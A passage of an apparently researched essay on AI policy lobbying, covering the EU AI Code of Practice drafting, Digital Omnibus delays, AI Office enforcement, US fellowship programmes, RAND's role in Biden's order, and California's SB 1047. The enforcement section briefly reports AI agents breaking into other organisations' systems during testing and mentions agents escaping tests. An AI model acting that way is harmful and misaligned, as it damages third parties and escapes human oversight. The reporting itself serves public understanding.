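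The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. An opening consultation received 427 submissions and a survey on the first draft received another 354, according to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and about four weeks, over Christmas, to comment on the second.

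The second draft also explains some of the changes. The first had required a developer's safety report to match the documents it used for its own decisions. The experts removed this requirement because some respondents warned that company lawyers might then insist on approving any research into systemic risks before it began. The experts don't say who raised the point, but a company would be most likely to know how its lawyers behave. If the warning was accurate, this lobbying was useful, since it removed a rule that could have discouraged safety research.

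Nearly 400 organisations took part in the process, but they did not have equal access. Companies that develop models could attend separate workshops with the chairs. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the reported list of invitations included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total, and European developers such as Mistral. The other 350 or so attended large online meetings where they could not unmute themselves or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Sources told the investigators that they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops.

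Civil-society groups got one workshop of their own, on 24 March 2025, after the third draft had appeared. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thanked the organisers for it in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* but acknowledged that little scope was left for substantial changes.

Google had complained to the Commission in January that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Separate workshops are also defensible, since only the developers know what their testing involves. The missing minutes are harder to justify, because other participants could not correct a company's claim about cost or feasibility if they never heard it.

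Corporate Europe Observatory also examined the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a partner award from Microsoft in late 2024. Accenture, which works with several large model developers, had bought the second, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, counted Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon among its paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties were legal and not automatically a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify any passage that the consultants changed.

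### Which risks a developer must assess

The first draft listed six systemic risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins: cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, the use of models to automate AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated risks that a developer must assess from others that it need only consider. Developers still had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination under the second draft, but this became optional in the third.

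Google and Microsoft had asked for that change. In confidential papers to member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory saw, they argued in identical wording that discrimination belonged among the optional risks. In its own confidential paper, Meta called the whole second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes.

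A written request that matches a later change is stronger evidence than a count of meetings, but it doesn't show why the experts agreed. They could have reached the same result from the Act, which ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities". Even a small, old model without such capabilities can reject job applicants unfairly. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues against this reading. Many applications depend on the largest models, so a bias in one of these models can spread much further. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions harm to fundamental rights.

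Some of the people who had negotiated that definition objected too. On 25 March 2025 a group of current and former members of the European Parliament, with Brando Benifei as the first signatory, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They argued that developers had to assess risks to democracy and fundamental rights, and that making this voluntary "was never the intention" of the deal. Benifei told Fortune, which published the letter, that he thought there was pressure from the United States. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would reply to the letter but would not take a position until the final draft.

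The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly met the objection, though discrimination did not regain its own entry among the risks. Every developer of these models must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside these four, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

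The final list of four compulsory risks keeps loss of control but drops discrimination. People who think that talk of extinction crowds out present harms could cite this as evidence, but the documented requests to demote discrimination came from Google and Microsoft. The final list also omits the first draft's separate entry for automated AI research, which many groups worried about extinction consider especially dangerous.

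### Outside testing and copyright

Parliament and FLI had wanted outside experts to assess the most capable models, which Microsoft opposed in 2023. The final Act left this out, but the third draft of the code asked developers to have independent experts evaluate these models, as techUK (2025), a British industry association, noted. Some technology associations called the outside assessments burdensome, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

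*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in Germany's lobby register, makes the most detailed objection. It names no company, but Microsoft very probably submitted it, since the register entry for Microsoft's German subsidiary changed on the date in the paper's file number. The paper points out that the Act allows either internal or external testing, and warns that few qualified assessors exist and that the science of testing is immature. It asks the experts to encourage outside assessment only when the model adds risks beyond those of existing models and the developer lacks the expertise to assess them but can find qualified assessors.

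The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exemptions, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through it, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exemptions resemble conditions in the paper. But a developer with plenty of in-house expertise must still let outsiders test its model, which the paper had argued against. The paper also proposed making harmful manipulation an optional risk category, but the final code kept it mandatory.

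Companies had more success on copyright. A participant from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Earlier drafts would have made developers check the copyright status of datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. In the third draft, developers only had to make reasonable efforts to get adequate information about such data. A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model likewise became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk.

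The third draft also dropped the key performance indicators, as LexisNexis (2025) reported. These were provisional measures of whether a company was keeping its promises. One was the share of evaluations for the highest risk tier that a developer repeated every six months, with a target of 100%. Without such measures, a company has more freedom to choose its methods, and it is harder for a regulator to show that the company has done too little.

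European business groups still found the draft too burdensome. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) warned in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the code's costs would hinder investment, especially in industrial uses of AI. Twelve digital associations called the draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the code would become weaker without them.

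### Who signed

The final code has 40 measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). By 1 August 2025, 26 companies had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic.

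Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)) and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", as TechInformed reported. That choice is consistent with Musk's warnings about dangerous AI, and it spared the company from making copyright commitments beyond what the law requires. No Chinese developer signed.

Google signed the code after months of doubt about whether it would, which suggests that it found the final text acceptable. Refusing also had disadvantages, so the signature doesn't show that the code was weak. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a company that doesn't sign has to persuade officials that its own methods are good enough. Signatories also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code.

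Civil society waited longer for a comparable body. The AI Office closed applications for the Act's Advisory Forum in September 2025. Seven months later, Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that the forum still did not exist and that 35 organisations and researchers were asking when it would. By November 2026, legislators had already amended the Act. The forum had by then held two meetings and elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology's European branch and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

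### The Digital Omnibus

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly concerns high-risk AI. Developers of systems for uses such as hiring and education were due to meet the Act's requirements from August 2026. Makers of products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, had another year to bring the AI in those products into compliance.

German industry wanted at least 24 more months for both groups. *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, a paper setting out its demands, also asked legislators to take industrial products out of the Act and leave them to the laws for each sector. Its best argument was that the AI Act's technical standards were late. Manufacturers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Without these, a company might have had to redesign and certify a product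 before it knew what the standard required.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, joined the calls for a delay. They asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. Mistral signed the code that summer. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. The Commission at first ruled one out, but in November it proposed the Omnibus.

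American pressure was broader. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill AI, and President Trump signed an order threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes or fines on American technology companies. In April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the Act. American companies also objected to the timing. When the code came out in July, the software association BSA (2025) welcomed the improvements but again asked for a change to the timetable.

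The EU later postponed part of the Act, but the delay is weak evidence that the US government caused it, since European manufacturers and some governments had also asked for it. The standards were late, which gave officials a reason to postpone even without any lobbying. The EU did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which American developers cared about most.

Opponents of the Omnibus also tried to argue in terms of competitiveness. Risto Uuk of FLI told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2025 that the Commission wanted to be friendly to business but was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". Members of Germany's Social Democratic party warned in 2026 that the proposed cuts would help foreign companies more than European ones and leave gaps in protection and inconsistent rules. The 35 signatories who wanted the Advisory Forum complained that legislators had tested the Omnibus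 only in "Reality Checks", meetings with a small group drawn mainly from industry.

In spring 2026 the trilogue on the Omnibus broke down, according to FLI's newsletter. The negotiators were arguing about machinery and medical devices. Parliament's centre-right, with German backing, wanted manufacturers to follow the laws for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. Several member states and the centre-left refused. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had pressed for the change and called EU rules a "corset" on industrial AI. His coalition partners, the Social Democrats, had written to their members of the European Parliament the day before, urging them to oppose any such weakening.

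Both sides had reasons to resume negotiating. A collapse of the talks in 2023 would have left the EU with no AI law, but in 2026 it would have left the existing law in place, and the high-risk requirements would have applied that August whether or not the standards were ready. That favoured opponents of weakening the Act, but some of them also wanted a ban on "nudification" apps, which was part of the same package. The negotiators eventually agreed, and the package took effect in July, just before the deadline.

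| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | none | 2 December 2026 |

Industry got delays of 16 and 12 months, while German industry had requested at least 24. The delays mainly hurt people whom high-risk systems may treat unfairly, such as job applicants, and the civil-society groups that speak for them. Groups worried about extinction lost much less, because the Act covers loss of control and weapons in its chapter on general-purpose models.

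Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model may have protected that chapter. Anthropic had decided not to release the model for fear that it could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had briefed the Commission on its abilities. Around the time the talks failed, Parliament's internal market committee invited the company to a hearing on the model. A proposal to postpone the rules for such models would have been hard to defend that month. But there was also less to gain from a delay, because those duties had been in force since the previous August and most of the leading developers had signed the code.

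### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to two groups in August 2026. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models, use outside evaluators and monitor them after release. More than 30 other companies had to explain why they had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Borak (2026) noted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests followed hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

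In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict a model or recall it from the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities so that it can test models itself. Its evaluation unit is small, but the Commission can call on 60 independent experts through a Scientific Panel, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported.

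On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered the first round (DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*). She said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture. The paper attributed to Microsoft had proposed in 2025 that companies report only confirmed serious incidents and leave out "near-misses".

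At the same meeting, Virkkunen said the AI Act obliges developers to have outside experts test very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Act's text lets developers choose internal testing instead, but companies that signed the code's safety chapter have promised outside evaluation. Meta could argue that it has no such duty.

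In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the Commission as already investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that information requests always come first and that investigations were also possible. Later that month, Pour Demain and two other groups, The Future Society and CeSIA, published a letter urging EU leaders to take every step the law allows, up to fines and removal from the market. The researcher Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament supported it. The groups argued that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

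The Commission may not have authority over the summer's most serious incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into other organisations' systems did so during testing, which lawyers say is covered by the Act's exemption for research. Microsoft had asked for such an exemption in 2023. Farrell had argued that spring that the Act covers systemic risks throughout a model's life, including pre-training, the first and main phase of training, if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe. If the lawyers are right, a company could keep its most dangerous model outside the Act until it goes on sale, even though an agent that escapes during a test can do damage long before then.

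## Fellows, advisers and officials inside government

Governments need people who understand AI to write and enforce rules like these, but have trouble hiring them. Fewer than 1% of people who finish a PhD in AI go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge recommendation for donors. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, has said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

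Governments get some of the experts they lack from universities, nonprofits and companies, and an outside organization sometimes keeps paying their salaries. The funder may hope to influence policy this way. Researchers can usually find out where an official worked before and who funded her, but her edits to policy drafts rarely become public.

### The Horizon fellowship

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, advertised fellowships in Washington for people interested in AI and biotechnology. It called managing the long-term effects of such technologies one of its top priorities. Fellows in Congress could expect to prepare hearings, brief members and draft legislation. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped launch Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), ran the first round and then turned the programme into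 a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Open Philanthropy paid almost $3 million for the first group of fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of US tax filings, shows $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Of this, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manage accounts for donors whom the filings don't name. The public therefore can't tell who supplied nearly half the money. Zwetsloot said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon refuses donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policies.

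Applicants to Horizon's fellowship answer written questions, attend interviews and complete a short paid test. Successful applicants train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then choose which offices to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews, but the office decides whether to take a fellow and directs the fellow's work. Placements last up to two years.

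Horizon offers its 2027 junior fellows $78,000 a year and its fellows $130,000, according to the call for applications in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. A new category of senior fellows will earn at least $190,000 and may advise senior decision-makers. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Senate Commerce Committee. Horizon also recruited experienced people in 2026 for faster placements in the executive branch to work on AI security, according to Opportunity Desk.

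Horizon, which recruits the fellows, counts more than 100 fellows and alumni and says that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. If these self-reported figures are roughly right, the later jobs probably matter more than the fellowships, because a donor pays for only a year or two, while an alumnus who becomes an official may stay for decades.

In October 2023, POLITICO's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Photographs showed at least two fellows at Schumer's closed forum in September 2023. Richard Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

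Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told POLITICO that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship wasn't meant to pursue particular policies. He said Horizon didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices.

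Horizon's placement procedure supports the part of his reply about offices, but the evidence on screening is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also wanted ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Horizon's fellowship page no longer has that wording. But even without screening, a programme whose best-known funder worried about catastrophe would attract many people who already shared that worry.

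Stretton's phrase about the industry overstates the facts. No AI company owns Horizon, and its main link to one is Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz told POLITICO that any returns would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

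The objection is more convincing when it doesn't rely on a profit motive. A senator's office has a limited budget, and a free expert on AI or biosecurity lets it do more work on those subjects than it would have paid for. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told POLITICO that groups concerned with present harms had nothing like the same money or coordination.

There is much less evidence that a fellow changed a policy. In 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, and Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the Horizon fellow was working on the plan. Blumenthal could have got the idea elsewhere, since Sam Altman had discussed licensing at Blumenthal's hearing in May. Licensing wasn't Anthropic's policy either, as its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it. Some other fellows had little to do with AI rules. Young's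 fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and one at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on a semiconductor law.

Cruz took up the complaint in 2024, when he was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. He asked four agencies about AI staff they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and nonprofits lend people to federal agencies while still paying them. In the committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he claimed that large AI companies were influencing Biden's policy "from the inside".

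Cruz named both Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, former head of Google. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), citing an earlier POLITICO report, recounts that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation had indirectly paid an official in the White House science office. Schmidt had invested heavily in AI companies, so donors worried about extinction were not the only ones funding officials this way. Cruz also complained that agencies don't have to report these staff loans to the government's personnel office, which is a fair criticism regardless of who is on loan.

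In 2025 critics on the right began to focus on Horizon's role in restricting chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* noted that Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited her with "supporting export controls". Another fellow had researched the controls at the bureau that administers them. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

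Banks may have taken a fellow because he already wanted tighter export controls. Many Republicans with no interest in extinction risk want to keep advanced chips from China's military. The newspaper also counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which suggests that both parties found the fellows useful. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of effective altruism.

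### RAND and Biden's executive order

Horizon's critics have rarely been able to identify wording that a fellow wrote. The RAND Corporation is a clearer example, because its staff reportedly supplied drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. POLITICO reported a further $10 million for biosecurity in May. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October, bringing the year's total to about $26 million.

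RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend all three gifts at his discretion. He had been the founding director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, and had then worked in the Biden White House until June 2022. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had checked the position for conflicts of interest and called him a "financially disinterested trustee".

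Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (AGORA, 2023) required developers of the most powerful models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Until the department set another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

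The order's main threshold was ten times higher than the one the EU agreed on six weeks later. The order also required the government's standards agency, NIST, to write guidance on testing models for biological and cyber risks, according to a summary by Senator Reed's office (2024).

At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House would issue the following week. In December, POLITICO reported a larger role. According to Cruz's summary of that report in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

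A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, quotes an AI researcher who told POLITICO that making the first recommendations went beyond technical assistance and amounted to an "influence operation". The accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, but in both it contributed at the start of drafting, when an outsider can still affect which options officials consider.

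Cruz also wrote that the order contains all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. The match would be stronger evidence of RAND's influence if Alstott had testified before RAND began advising the White House. If he was already working on the order, he may have been recommending provisions he knew officials were considering. Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it, so he had a reason to exaggerate RAND's role.

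Alstott initially wanted stricter rules. In April 2023 he emailed members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, a detailed licensing plan that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was unfinished and wasn't a RAND report. Biden's order didn't include the licences and only required developers to report what they were doing. This was much weaker than Alstott's plan, but stronger than the fallback of no reporting duty.

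The White House might have written a similar rule without RAND. FLI's pause letter and Altman's Senate testimony had both called for government oversight of powerful models earlier that year. Biden's staff also included people with a background like Matheny's. While he was at the White House, Matheny had hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so no donor was paying for his time in office.

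Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. He told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner itself cautioned that ties to a think tank don't show that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, so they would have known who was likely to read a draft and what form it should take. This access gave their advice an advantage over equally good advice from a stranger, but the shared background doesn't show whether officials accepted the advice out of loyalty or because they found it sound.

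RAND's success with the order was short-lived. In an April 2024 paper, its researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider more permanent legislation. Congress passed no such law, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. AEI's *2025 Tech Year in Review* (2025) counts the revocation among the Trump administration's measures in support of AI.

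### Sacks and Musk in the Trump administration

Trump gave posts to technology investors and founders themselves. David Sacks, an early PayPal executive and a partner in the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served as a special government employee, a status for temporary officials that let him keep his position at the firm.

Federal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks two, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the first, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency-related assets. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied that he was using his position to benefit himself.

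The figure of 449 is a loose measure, because most technology start-ups now have some tie to AI and many of the stakes may be small. Still, almost any important decision on AI would probably affect some of them. A waiver makes such decisions lawful, but the financial interest remains.

Sacks's opinions also align with his investments. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he has long favoured light regulation and presents it as necessary to beat China. An investor who sincerely believed this would make much the same decisions as one who only wanted his shares to rise. But Sacks has taken at least one position that self-interest wouldn't obviously predict. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which he signed with two other officials, called for the government to test the most advanced models for national-security risks.

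Sacks used his office to attack the groups that warn of catastrophe. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said had received $1 billion from donors such as Moskovitz. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But China and the United States differ in many ways besides these donors, including how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes. The $1 billion also includes money for studying the risks, not just for publicity.

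In March 2026 he wrote that Biden's AI staff had gone to Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). Some of the staff did join Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. But Pirate Wires, a publication critical of Biden's approach, found that most of his senior AI officials had moved to universities and think tanks. A later job is weak evidence about an official's earlier decisions unless the official was already hoping for it at the time.

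One dispute inside the administration was over how much power Sacks should have. A leaked draft of Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws would have given Sacks "immense influence", according to *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* (2025), an article that the Institute for Family Studies reposted. The headline shows that he had opponents among Trump's supporters.

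Sacks had left the post by 22 May 2026, when *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) called him the former AI and crypto czar. It reported that he and Mark Zuckerberg had played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an order on AI. If that is right, Sacks didn't need the office to influence the president. Conflict-of-interest rules mainly apply to people while they hold a post, but a president can also take advice from people outside government.

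Elon Musk had paid for FLI's first grants, signed the pause letter and called for a federal department of AI. But in early 2025 he led Trump's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which cut staff and contracts across the government. The role gave him power over agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them. He also owned xAI, which competed with the companies that a federal department of AI would oversee.

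In February 2025 the consultancy FGS Global (2025) noted reports that DOGE might cut up to 500 jobs at NIST, including staff of the AI Safety Institute. The reports don't show that Musk singled out the institute or knew its staff might be cut, and DOGE was also reducing staff at many agencies unrelated to AI. Still, such cuts are hard to reconcile with Musk's warnings about AI, and a critic could point out that xAI would have gained from weaker oversight. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and fell out publicly with Trump within days.

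### Expert groups and the AI Office in Brussels

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member expert group on AI that included Jaan Tallinn, academics, consumer advocates and representatives of companies such as Google and IBM. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines contain a short passage on possible longer-term concerns, with a recommendation to reassess them regularly. Tallinn would have welcomed such a passage, but other members could have wanted it too, and as one of 52 he couldn't insist on anything. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose AI, so he can't have had much effect on that part of the draft.

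People also move between European governments and companies in both directions. Cédric O went from a French ministry to Mistral. Aura Salla worked for the Commission, then led Meta's EU lobbying, and in 2024 won a seat in the European Parliament. Advocacy groups also hire former officials, as FLI did with the former Dutch diplomat Mark Brakel. These people are useful to companies and advocacy groups because they know the procedures and the officials. Salla's public voting record can't show whether her years at Meta made a difference, because her centre-right group has generally wanted lighter rules anyway.

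In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that many officials in the EU AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He wrote that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence there and could affect how the EU regulates companies, at the expense of an approach based on human rights.

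The AI Office has to choose which companies and risks to examine first, and the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, so a few people with similar views can set the priorities. But a link to effective altruism could mean anything from attending a conference to having a career funded by the movement's donors. Those donors have also funded much of the research on whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control. An office that hires people who can do this research will therefore end up with many who have such links, even if it never asks about their beliefs.

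The office's decisions so far don't fit the suspicion very well. The code of practice puts catastrophic and security risks first, but outside experts drafted it. The office's first requests for information, in August 2026, covered missing summaries of training data, mainly a copyright issue, and the security of advanced models. After that summer's hacking incidents, officials with no ties to effective altruism would probably have asked OpenAI and Anthropic the same security questions.

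## State AI safety laws, federal preemption and the White House

Biden could order developers to report on their models, but requiring them to get a licence before building one would have taken an act of Congress. Such a law looked possible in September 2023. Altman had discussed licensing at a Senate hearing that May, and Blumenthal and Hawley had since included it in a bipartisan proposal. By spring 2024, licensing had lost much of its appeal in Congress.

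### Licensing loses support in Congress

IBM and Meta led the opposition. Both publish models that anyone can download and alter, and a licence is hard to apply once the maker no longer controls the copies. In December 2023 they founded the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open development. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch joined the same loose campaign. Its lobbyists told Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would hand America's lead to China.

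Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that he was "freaked out" by the most advanced models. A year later, while helping to lead the House task force on AI, he told POLITICO that he couldn't legislate without knowing "what is the threat or the harm". The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. He thought his colleagues had become more realistic about AI's dangers.

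The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but both men have technical degrees and could have reached these opinions on their own. In May 2024, Schumer's group of senators ended its forums with a policy roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year in public money for AI and didn't propose licences.

### What SB 1047 required

California's legislature was by then considering SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced on 7 February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a cost of more than $100 million.

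Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year, report safety incidents within 72 hours and leave employees free to warn the authorities. The state's attorney general could sue developers that broke the rules.

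Earlier versions were stricter in some respects. Developers would have certified their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. The division would have reviewed these yearly certificates, according to a California State Senate analysis. The bill also covered data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second, whose operators would have had to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model. At full capacity, such a data centre would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

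In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they proposed it or help its author promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the sentence about extinction and had received grants from Open Philanthropy. Another was Encode Justice (now Encode), the youth group that FLI helps fund. The third was Economic Security California Action, an offshoot of a group that Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped start.

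Opponents pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company that might have profited from the audits. He gave up his stake. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee praised the bill as a strong framework for oversight given the sponsors' main worry, the possible "loss of control of autonomous AI systems".

### Who got which amendments

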